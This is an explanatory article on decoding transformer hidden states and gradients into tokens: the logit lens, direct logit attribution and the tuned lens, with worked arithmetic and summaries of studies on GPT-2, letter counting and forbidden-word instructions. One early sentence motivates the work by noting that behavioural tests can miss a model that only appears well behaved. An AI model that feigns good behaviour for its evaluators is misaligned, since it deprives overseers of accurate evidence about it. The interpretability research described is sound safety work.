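# Reading token predictions and gradients inside transformer language models

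## How does a transformer turn hidden states into a token prediction?

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes text and assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. The model computes these probabilities through dozens of layers, each passing the next one long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. Since 2020, researchers have been decoding these lists into tokens, at first with the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to the lists from an earlier layer. Later they did the same with gradients, the numbers that pass backward through the network during training.

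Researchers decode a model's hidden states partly for safety reasons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that understanding of how models work lags behind what the models can do, and they argue that behavioural tests alone can miss a model that only appears well behaved. Decoding hidden states is one of the less demanding ways to look inside a model, but readers need to know which hidden states were decoded to judge the results.

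### From text to hidden states

In *Backward Lens*, Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) ran the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for" through GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model splits the prompt into six tokens, "L", "ion", "el", "Messi", "plays" and "for", and continues it with "Barcelona", which was true at the time. Another model would split the text differently. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) mention that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum".

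The model first looks up each of the prompt's six tokens in the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 then adds a second vector to each to encode the token's position in the prompt. In GPT-2 medium, each vector has 1,024 numbers, and this length, usually written d, stays the same at every layer. The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, so our prompt has six hidden states at each layer.

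Each layer then changes the hidden states in two ways. Its attention part moves information between positions. Several heads work in parallel, each computing three shorter vectors from every hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the second position's value the head copies to the first. A mask prevents each position from receiving information from positions to its right, so the state at "for" can receive information from "Messi", but not the reverse.

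The layer's other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. In GPT-2 medium, it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that reduces it to 1,024 again. Barez and colleagues say that much factual recall happens in MLPs, so the step from Messi to his club probably depends heavily on them.

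Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each computes a vector and adds it. Leaving out normalisation for the moment, Barez and colleagues write layer l as

h′ = h_(l−1) + Attn_l(h_(l−1))

h_l = h′ + MLP_l(h′)

and substituting each layer into the next gives

h_L = h_0 + the sum, over all layers k, of (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k).

In GPT-2 medium, the last hidden state at "for" is the sum of 49 vectors: the embedding, 24 attention outputs and 24 MLP outputs.

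In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) base their account of transformers on this sum, which they call the residual stream. They treat it as a channel that does no computing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer subtracts it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. They also point out that the stream has no natural axes, because rotating every matrix that touches it in the same way leaves the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate of a hidden state, such as the 300th number, to mean anything by itself, and anyone who wants to interpret the vector has to find meaningful directions some other way.

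*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that keeps several parallel vectors at each position instead of one, and mixes them with a learned matrix at every step. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of this design, warns that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not apply directly to models with several.

### Normalisation

The total can grow as a model adds dozens of vectors together. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and found that the variance of the hidden states rises roughly exponentially with depth in the most common design. Models handle this growth by rescaling vectors before using them, and there are two standard methods.

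LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias:

LayerNorm(h) = gain × (h − mean) / √(variance + ε) + bias

RMSNorm skips the mean. It divides by the root mean square of the entries and multiplies by a gain, usually with no bias:

RMSNorm(h) = gain × h / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the vector (2, 4, 4, 6), with every gain at 1 and no bias, LayerNorm gives (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41) and RMSNorm gives (0.47, 0.94, 0.94, 1.41). LayerNorm keeps only how far each entry lies from the average, while RMSNorm changes the vector's length but not its direction.

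Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm because they hypothesized that LayerNorm's benefit comes from rescaling and that recentring is unnecessary. Their models performed about as well with RMSNorm as with LayerNorm and ran 7% to 64% faster. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, but most open models since 2023 use RMSNorm, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among them. The two methods give the same result for any vector whose mean is zero. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, proved that removing the mean from the embeddings and from everything the layers add makes it possible to replace LayerNorm with RMSNorm in a model of GPT-2's type without changing its outputs.

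Where the normalisation sits matters more for what follows. Write F for an attention or MLP part:

post-norm: h_new = Norm(h + F(h))

pre-norm: h_new = h + F(Norm(h))

The original 2017 transformer was post-norm. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, which is why these models need learning-rate warm-up. They also showed that pre-norm models can train without it. GPT-2 already used pre-norm, which has since become the predominant choice, according to *GeoNorm* (2026).

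In a pre-norm model, the layers work from normalised copies of the stream, while the stream itself is not normalised, so the sum of 49 vectors is exact. The total is therefore unscaled when it reaches the top, and the model must apply an extra step, called the final normalisation, before it can make a prediction. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) counts 25 LayerNorms in GPT-2, which matches the smallest version, with two in each of its twelve layers plus the final one.

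In a post-norm model, every normalisation changes the accumulated total. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a chess-playing post-norm transformer, explains why this makes it harder to justify decoding an intermediate state directly. In a pre-norm model, the state can go straight into the final normalisation and the output step, but doing the same in a post-norm model would skip the transformations still to come.

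A third placement normalises both the input and the output of F. Kim and colleagues count Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as examples, whereas *LayerRoPE* (2026) classifies OLMo 2 as post-norm. Under either label, the stream remains a plain sum as long as the normalisation acts on F's output before the addition.

### Logits, softmax and token rank

Once the last layer has finished, one matrix produces the prediction:

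logits = W_U · norm(h)

Here h is the last hidden state at "for", norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-2. Each row is that token's unembedding vector and has d numbers, like the hidden state. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the normalised state. So "Barcelona" gets a high logit if the state points in roughly the direction of Barcelona's row, and the logit scales with the length of that vector. The same step works at all six positions. At "plays" it predicts the next word, but that prediction isn't needed here because the prompt already contains the word.

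Despite its name, the unembedding matrix W_U doesn't necessarily turn a vector back into the token it came from. Elhage and colleagues explain why using a transformer with no layers, which only looks up a token's embedding and multiplies it by W_U. The best this model can do is predict which token tends to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack", and a matrix that merely returned "Barack" would be useless for that. GPT-2 complicates this because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while many larger models learn separate ones.

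Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(logit_k) / sum of exp(logit_j) over all tokens j

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "Barcelona", 3 for "Madrid" and 2 for "Paris". Softmax would turn these into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax never changes the order, so sorting by logit and sorting by probability give the same list. A token's rank is its place in that list, so "Barcelona" has rank 1 and "Paris" has rank 3, though some authors start counting at 0. Rank doesn't show how far apart the scores are, and "Madrid" would still be second if its logit were 3.99.

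### The backward pass

Backpropagation computes how each number in the model affects the result, which training requires. It starts from a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the prediction is. For language models this is usually −log p(target), where the target is the token the trainer wants the model to predict. Katz and colleagues chose "Paris" as the target for the Messi prompt because they were studying how training would overwrite the fact. In the three-token example, the loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.4.

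The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is p − 1 for the target token and p for every other token. That gives 0.67 for "Barcelona", 0.24 for "Madrid" and −0.91 for "Paris". Raising a logit slightly would increase the loss if its derivative is positive and decrease the loss if it is negative.

Getting from there to the hidden states takes the chain rule and one more object. If some step of the computation turns a vector x into a vector y, its Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which y_i changes as x_j changes. Multiply it by a small change in x and the result is, to a first approximation, the change in y. The Jacobian of a multiplication by W_U is just W_U. For RMSNorm, with the gain and ε left out and r for the root mean square of h, it is

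(1/r) · (I − h hᵀ / (d r²))

where I is the identity matrix. Zhang and Sennrich derive this factor. The term after the minus sign cancels any change along h itself, as it must, because making h longer leaves RMSNorm(h) where it was.

Backpropagation multiplies by the transposes of these matrices in reverse order. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to y, then the derivative with respect to x is Jᵀg. The first step multiplies the list of logit derivatives, one per vocabulary entry, by the transpose of W_U to produce a vector of d numbers. The next step takes this vector back through the final normalisation, and later steps take it through the layers from last to first. Each hidden state along the way gets a gradient vector of its own length. This vector is also called a vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, and Katz and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the hidden state of the backward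 pass.

A backward pass computes the gradient of a loss without writing out the Jacobian of the whole stack. In GPT-2 medium, the Jacobian from a middle layer's state at "for" to the final state at the same position has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about a million. Computing all of them takes 1,024 backward passes, one for each number in the final state, whereas the gradient of a single loss takes one. The matrix holds only for this prompt and for small changes to the middle layer's state, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

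The loss depends only on the prediction at "for", so after the last layer the gradients at the other five positions are zero. In lower layers, gradients also reach those positions, because attention copies information from "Messi" and the other tokens into "for", and gradients flow back through the same connections. In the forward direction, a change to one hidden state can affect its own position and all later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper of July 2026, sets up its Jacobians this way.

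### Why either vector might be readable as tokens

A hidden state, a gradient vector and a row of W_U all have d numbers, so W_U can be multiplied by either of the first two and the result sorted. A better reason than matching lengths to expect a meaningful result is that each layer adds its output to the hidden state.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream. If layer 12 adds a component in the direction of Barcelona's unembedding vector, and no later layer cancels it, that component will still be there when the model applies the unembedding matrix W_U. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer published on Hugging Face, describes decoding the state at layer 12 as assuming that the remaining layers contribute nothing.

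Each layer also adds to the gradient, but in reverse order, from the last layer to the first. A pre-norm layer computes h + F(Norm(h)), so its Jacobian is the identity plus a second term, and the gradient below the layer equals the gradient above it plus a correction. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation, the gradient at the top of the residual stream is a weighted sum of unembedding vectors. The weights are the predicted probabilities, except for the correct token, whose weight is the −0.91 given earlier. Some of this sum can remain in the gradient at the bottom of the stream.

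The resulting list of tokens may not be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembedding vectors occupy a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions. A layer could therefore store "a football club in Spain" in a form that matches no unembedding vector and that only a later layer converts into "Barcelona". W_U would still return a ranked list, as it does for any vector. When Katz and colleagues decoded a vector of zeros in GPT-2 medium, the top tokens were a comma, "the" and "and".

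Decoding a hidden state shows what the state holds now, while decoding a gradient shows which change to the state would raise a given token's score. The gradient of a loss points towards a higher loss, so the change that raises the score is in the opposite direction. At "for", the state may decode strongly to "Barcelona" while the gradient decodes to "Paris", because the researchers picked "Paris" as the target.

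## What does the logit lens show at each layer?

To apply the logit lens to the Messi prompt at layer 12 of GPT-2 medium, a researcher would:

1. run the model on the prompt and save the hidden state at "for" after layer 12
2. apply the model's own final normalisation to it
3. multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U
4. sort the tokens by logit, or apply softmax first to get probabilities.

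For the hidden state h_l after layer l, this is

z_l = W_U · norm(h_l)

The method needs no training, and a single run of the model produces the hidden states for every layer and position. Researchers usually show the results as a heatmap with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. Lincroft and colleagues describe each cell as holding the top token and one number, such as that token's probability or rank.

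At the last layer, the lens must match the model's real output, so comparing the two is a good test of the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) corrects an earlier version that applied the final normalisation twice at that layer. With RMSNorm, the second application multiplies each coordinate by its gain again, which can change how the candidate tokens rank.

### Deleting the later layers

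In a pre-norm model, the last hidden state is h_l plus everything the later layers add. The model's real logits are therefore

W_U · norm(h_l + the sum, over all layers k after l, of (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k))

Removing the sum of the later layers' updates from the formula for the final logits gives the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) interprets it the same way for pre-norm models.

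Replacing the deleted outputs with zero is somewhat arbitrary. Belrose and colleagues point out that the later layers' outputs may average far from zero, and that the model may have come to rely on that average as a constant. Deleting it can produce nonsense, which is one reason early layers are often unreadable.

### The 2020 results on GPT-2

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020) by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger. The post shows heatmaps for the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers decoded to nonsense or to simple guesses with the right part of speech, and the guesses improved with depth, though not every position showed all of these stages. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" and a later one was the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", which the abstract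 continues with "billion", the early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma.

A heatmap of top tokens omits lower-ranked tokens, so nostalgebraist also plotted how the model's final top prediction ranked at each layer, whether or not it was correct. In most cases, that token was already near the top by the middle layers, even where it wasn't yet first.

Another set of plots compared whole distributions using the KL divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q stands in for a distribution p:

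KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens k of p(k) · log(p(k) / q(k))

The divergence between the final prediction (p) and each layer's decoded prediction (q) dropped abruptly after the first layer and then shrank smoothly. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so decoding the embedding itself mostly returns the input token. After one layer, the decoded lists already looked more like the final output than like the input. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 discards the input token almost at once, having expected a gradual change from early layers that resemble the input to late layers that resemble the output.

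A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence isn't a distance, because swapping the two distributions, p and q, changes its value. For example, if "Barcelona", "Madrid" and "Paris" have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, their divergence from an even split is 0.27 with the even split as q and 0.31 with it as p. The difference becomes enormous when q gives almost no probability to the tokens p favours, as happens when q is the embedding, which puts nearly all of its probability on the input token. nostalgebraist then added plots that put the input first, and these showed a much smaller jump after the first layer. The input token's rank also often stayed in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, so the first layer had not erased it.

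Copying a rare word gave the strangest result. The prompt began "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continued "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked very low at that position until the last few layers. The information wasn't necessarily lost, because attention can fetch a word from an earlier position at any layer. At the position of the first "plasma", the word kept an unusually high rank through the layers.

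The logit lens depends on the model using similar coordinates from layer to layer. A model could instead rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same function, but W_U would then decode the middle layers to gibberish. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 keeps its coordinates stable: this is easier when layers only add to the state, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours many small changes over one big one.

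*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) cites work by Geva and colleagues (2022) in which the top-ranked token becomes fixed before the last layer, and the remaining layers only adjust how far it leads the other tokens. Lioubashevski and colleagues (2024) found that the tokens ranked below it become fixed one after another.

### Other models

In May 2021, nostalgebraist released a notebook that applies the logit lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including GPT-Neo and CTRL. The notebook also has an analysis of what the attention and MLP parts contribute within each layer, and a test of a variant decoder.

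GPT-Neo was the difficult case. Researchers discuss the notebook in the comments on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a post about how that model completes sentences. One describes the lens as pretty decent on GPT-2 models of various sizes and basically useless on GPT-Neo, where every layer before the last decodes to very unlikely tokens. The larger GPT-Neo models do slightly better. The variant keeps the last layer and deletes only the ones in between:

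z_l = W_U · norm(h_l + F_L(h_l))

where F_L(h_l) is what the last layer adds when it receives h_l directly. Another commenter understood this to have fixed the problem. Belrose and colleagues call it only partly successful, and their example from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo has no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

They also found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT, the top token is often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. So the quick disappearance of the input token that surprised nostalgebraist in GPT-2 doesn't happen in all transformers.

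### What a heatmap supports

If "Barcelona" is the top token at layer 12, the output step would predict "Barcelona" from the state at that layer. But the model may not have settled on "Barcelona", and layers 13 to 24 may not use the part of the state that decodes to it. Barez and colleagues call the logit lens correlational because a decoded token is at most information that someone could recover from the state.

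Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. GPT-2's handling of "plasma" is an example of the second problem. Halawi and colleagues (2023) found overwriting when the examples in a prompt were misleading. The accuracy of the decoded answers peaked at intermediate layers and then fell. To find out whether a model uses a decoded token, researchers need to change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output.

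### Splitting a logit among components

The logit lens decodes the running total at each layer, while direct logit attribution decodes the separate vectors that make up that total. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents direct logit attribution as an extension of the logit lens to individual components, such as one attention head or one MLP.

Only the final normalisation prevents an exact split of the logit, because the root mean square r in RMSNorm depends on all the components together. Researchers take r from the model's actual run and treat it as a constant. The logit of token t is then

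logit_t = sum over components c of (gain × c) · u_t / r

where u_t is the token's unembedding vector. LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean from each component, and its bias adds one more term.

Suppose a model has a gain of 1 and hidden states of two numbers. Its three components are an embedding of (1, 2), an attention head that adds (2, −3) and an MLP that adds (4, 2). The final state is (7, 1), and r is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5. The unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "Barcelona" and (1, 3) for "Madrid".

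| Component | Vector | "Barcelona" | "Madrid" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Attention head | (2, −3) | 0.2 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| MLP | (4, 2) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The MLP supplies two thirds of the logit for "Barcelona", but it adds just as much to "Madrid", and adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the softmax output. The head hardly raises "Barcelona" but determines the outcome by lowering "Madrid", which is visible only in the last column. For this reason, many studies break down the difference between two logits by component instead of breaking down a single logit.

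These terms don't measure the effect of removing a component. If the MLP added nothing, the final state would be (3, −1), r would fall to 2.24, and the logit for "Barcelona" would be 2.24. Subtracting the MLP's term from the total gives 1.0 instead. The lead over "Madrid" would grow from 1.0 to 2.24, even though the MLP's entry in the last column is zero.

The arithmetic holds in real models. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) tested models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on labelling a new sentence "foo" or "bar" based on labelled examples. They measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In the two models for which they give figures, the sum of the components' terms differed from the model's own value by less than 0.05 on average.

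But the attribution goes to whichever component wrote last. In Qwen3-4B, with twelve examples in the prompt, the correct label led by 0.68. Attention in the last six layers contributed 0.66 to this lead, and attention in the nine layers before them contributed only 0.14. Gao and Gao then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. They made pairs of prompts that differed in one sentence and had different correct labels, then copied the outputs of twenty heads, all from those nine earlier layers. With rare words as labels, this reproduced 60% of the effect of switching prompts. Those heads collect the label, and much of their influence reaches the logits only after later layers have processed their output.

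### When a later head erases an earlier one

A component can also get a large term for a contribution that a later component cancels. If one head adds 1.6 to the lead of "Barcelona" and a later head removes it by writing the opposite vector, attribution lists 1.6 for the first and −1.6 for the second. The two terms correctly sum to zero, but a researcher who looks only at the first head will think it affects the output.

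Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with hidden states of 512 numbers. The head is in the first layer. To track its output b through the model, they computed how much of it was present in each later state a:

projection ratio = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

On 300 samples of training text, the median ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of the eight heads there write in the opposite direction to the early head's output and together remove about 91% of it. When the researchers subtracted that output from the input used to compute these six heads' values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, which shows that the heads remove the output in response to it.

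Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts on which attribution gives the early head a large term. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". A head that helps the model choose "bottom" over "top" must be using something in that sentence. Yet when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its term hardly changed on any of the four prompts. Other heads' large terms did not persist when their input was replaced in the same way. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, which can cancel the spurious terms, and also using activation patching.

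That is one head in one small model, but cancellation in general is common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, split logits among single MLP neurons and attention channels in eighteen models, and found that the terms against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net total. The number of components that matter therefore depends on which total they are measured against. A single prediction rests on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the sum of absolute values, but on dozens when measured against the net. Oskin prefers the smaller count and has some experimental support for it. In a model of GPT-2 small's design, eight components were enough to produce the same token when every other neuron and channel at that position was set to zero, whereas eight random ones never were.

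### Letter counting

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, used the lens to investigate why language models are bad at counting letters. They tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, so guessing would score 33%, and most models did little better. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered 1, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the three answers about equally often.

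The hidden states nevertheless contain the count. In most layers, linear classifiers trained on the state at the end of the word recovered the count more than 80% of the time for words they had never seen, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

Datta and colleagues took about 100 wrong answers from each of two models and applied the lens twice per layer, before the attention part and before the MLP, to see where the answer goes wrong. At each point they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the count the model eventually gave. The gap opened late in both models. In Qwen2.5-3B, the next-to-last MLP widened it by about 4 percentage points, the last attention part by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP produced nearly all of the effect,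 at 7.5 points. They also report that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of its habitual answer by about 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the total of about 17 points from that layer's attention part and MLP.

The authors describe this as late components suppressing a correct answer, but their lens results support only a weaker claim. They chose prompts the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive by the end, and it can grow because the wrong answer rises even if the right one doesn't fall. A gap near zero in the middle layers may only mean that neither number had much probability yet. Patching gives some further support for suppression. When the authors restored the activations of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a run on the uncorrupted prompt, the correct answer became less likely. The safest reading is that the count is present in the hidden states, mostly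 at the word itself, and that the last two layers shift the prediction towards a stock answer.

### Forbidden words

Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the obvious word. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word for 624 of the questions. These failures were most common where the model would have been nearly certain of the word without the instruction, so Rana compared failures and successes at similar levels of certainty.

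In layers 0 to 21 of the model's 28, the lens gave the forbidden word a probability near zero in every condition. The curves separated in layers 22 to 27. On prompts where the word had a probability of at least 0.8 without the instruction, its probability with the instruction ended at 0.86 when the model failed to follow it and 0.22 when it succeeded. In the successes, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell. Without the instruction, the curves for the same two groups of prompts were almost identical, ending at 0.94 and 0.93. A token can climb thousands of ranks while its probability stays close to zero, so the flat curves up to layer 21 may miss changes in the word's rank.

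On these prompts, direct logit attribution implicated the last MLP, which added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes. The last attention part subtracted 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Rana split only the forbidden word's logit, so the MLP may have raised competing words' logits too, as in the worked example, where it added 2.0 for both cities. The 2.7 difference between the MLP's contributions in failures and successes is therefore better evidence than either contribution alone.

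Rana also patched hidden states from runs without the instruction into runs with it, at the position where the answer begins. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by at most 0.07 up to layer 25, by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. The effect at layer 27 had to be large, because the state after the final layer determines the prediction, so replacing it restores the answer given without the instruction. The small effects up to layer 25 are more informative. They show that even when the patched state contains no information about the instruction, the last two layers can still get it from other positions and lower the word's probability, which fits the late fall seen with the lens. In failures, the same patch lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the instruction had on average made the forbidden word more likely in those runs.

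## Why do early layers look like noise, and does a trained lens fix this?

In many models, the logit lens decodes the lower layers into lists of unrelated tokens. Belrose and colleagues attribute much of this to representational drift, meaning that a model may represent the same thing along different directions at different layers. The unembedding matrix W_U fits the directions used at the last layer, so it can decode earlier layers incorrectly. In 2023 they trained the tuned lens to correct for this drift, and it predicts a model's output far better than the logit lens. Researchers have since questioned how much of the improvement comes from the hidden states and how much comes from the lens itself.

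Suppose again that hidden states have two numbers and that the unembedding vectors are (2, 1) for "Barcelona" and (1, 3) for "Madrid". A state of (1, 4) at layer 12 gives dot products of 6 and 13, so the logit lens ranks "Madrid" first. Suppose also that the later layers always swap the two numbers. The final state is then (4, 1), the dot products are 9 and 7, and the model predicts "Barcelona". The layer 12 state already had the information needed for this prediction, but the logit lens gives the wrong ranking because it applies W_U before the numbers are swapped.

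### Do directions really change with depth?

Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how the coordinates vary together, across the layers of Pythia 12B. Two coordinates with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the matrices. With those two removed, the similarity between two layers' matrices falls steadily as the layers get further apart. The last layer's matrix also often differs sharply from the ones just before it, which is a problem for a method that treats every state as if it came from the last layer.

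This shows that the hidden states as a whole change shape, but not that the direction representing any particular concept changes. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measures how much these directions change for 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 models. For each concept, Henry used pairs of sentences, one that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. At each layer, subtracting the average hidden state of the sentences that don't express it from the average of those that do gives the concept's direction. Henry then compared the directions at the start and end of a range of layers in which the two groups become easier to tell apart, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged and 0 if the two directions are perpendicular. The average was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97.

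Henry points out that he estimated each layer's direction separately, so "rotation" here means a difference between two estimates, not an observed movement. Still, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports a similar result for steering directions, vectors that researchers add to a hidden state to change a model's behaviour. The exception was a direction for a risk-taking persona, which kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers.

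Besides drift, a layer may be unreadable because it doesn't contain the answer yet. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models of GPT-2 small's design and found that the final prediction becomes the top-ranked token and stays there from layer 9.2 on average, and only from the last layer for 39% of positions. If the model produced this prediction by rotating earlier content towards W_U, a rotation should account for most of the change in the state over those layers, but the best-fitting rotation accounted for 38%. The state also grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can do. Oskin concludes that the late layers add the answer as new content. A decoder can't test this conclusion, because the resulting state is the same whether the model added the answer or rotated it into place.

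In these models, attention's output is 75 to 96 degrees from the final prediction at every layer. Oskin thinks this is useful because attention averages vectors from several positions, which would blur together any next-token predictions they contained. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the directions W_U reads. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector and nothing was averaged, the ratio dropped to 1.05. So some of what looks like noise may be information that the model uses but keeps away from the directions W_U reads, and it may not correspond to any next token.

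### How the tuned lens works

The logit lens is also biased towards certain tokens, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the model in which they found nothing interpretable before layer 21. They averaged the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and computed the KL divergence between the two averages. It was 4 to 5 bits for most layers. For comparison, the same measure is 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and those of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times its size.

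A bias of this size makes it hard to read a heatmap as a model updating its prediction in response to evidence. A rational reasoner's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction known in advance, but someone who knows that the lens always underrates "the" can predict, without looking at the text, that the probability of "the" will rise in later layers.

Belrose and colleagues changed the logit lens in two ways. They first put a learned constant vector b_l in place of the deleted outputs of the later layers. They then added a learned matrix A_l to convert layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer:

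z_l = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

In the two-number example, the right A_l swaps the coordinates and b_l is zero. Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, which the paper calls a translator. The model's weights, including W_U, don't change.

Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise

KL(final prediction ‖ prediction decoded at layer l)

averaged over a large amount of text. The target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, and not the token that actually comes next. This removes any incentive for the translator to learn things about the text that the model itself doesn't know. It does not stop the translator from doing work at layer 12 that the model only does at layer 20, and this matters later.

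Each translator starts with A_l as the identity matrix, so before training the lens is identical to the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. A machine with eight A40 GPUs can train a full set of translators in under an hour. For GPT-2 medium, each translator has about a million parameters, while an unembedding matrix has about 51 million. Belrose and colleagues also tried training a separate unembedding matrix for each layer, but found that this needed more training and often led to worse predictions.

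### How much better it predicts

They judged the lenses mainly by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p(next token). A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models and in GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model they tested. It was also much less biased. In the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, it did better whether or not the lenses kept the last transformer layer, so its advantage is separate from the benefit of keeping that layer, as nostalgebraist's variant does.

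A translator trained on one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only a small loss of accuracy. The loss is larger where the two layers' covariance matrices are less alike (the rank correlation between similarity and loss is −0.78), which fits the idea that translators correct for drift. Translators also still work after the model is fine-tuned. A set trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a set trained on Vicuna directly.

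*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a more concrete sense of the improvement. It lists how often each lens ranks the correct next token first in a 12-layer model, over 204,800 tokens of text:

| Decoded after | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Layer 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Layer 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| Layer 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Layer 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| Layer 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

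The tuned lens triples the score after the first layer, but from a very low base. Halfway through the model, it is still right only half as often as at the end. In the same data, the correct token ranks first at some layer for 47% of positions, compared with 39% at the last layer. So for at least 8% of positions, the tuned lens ranks the correct token first at an earlier layer but not at the last.

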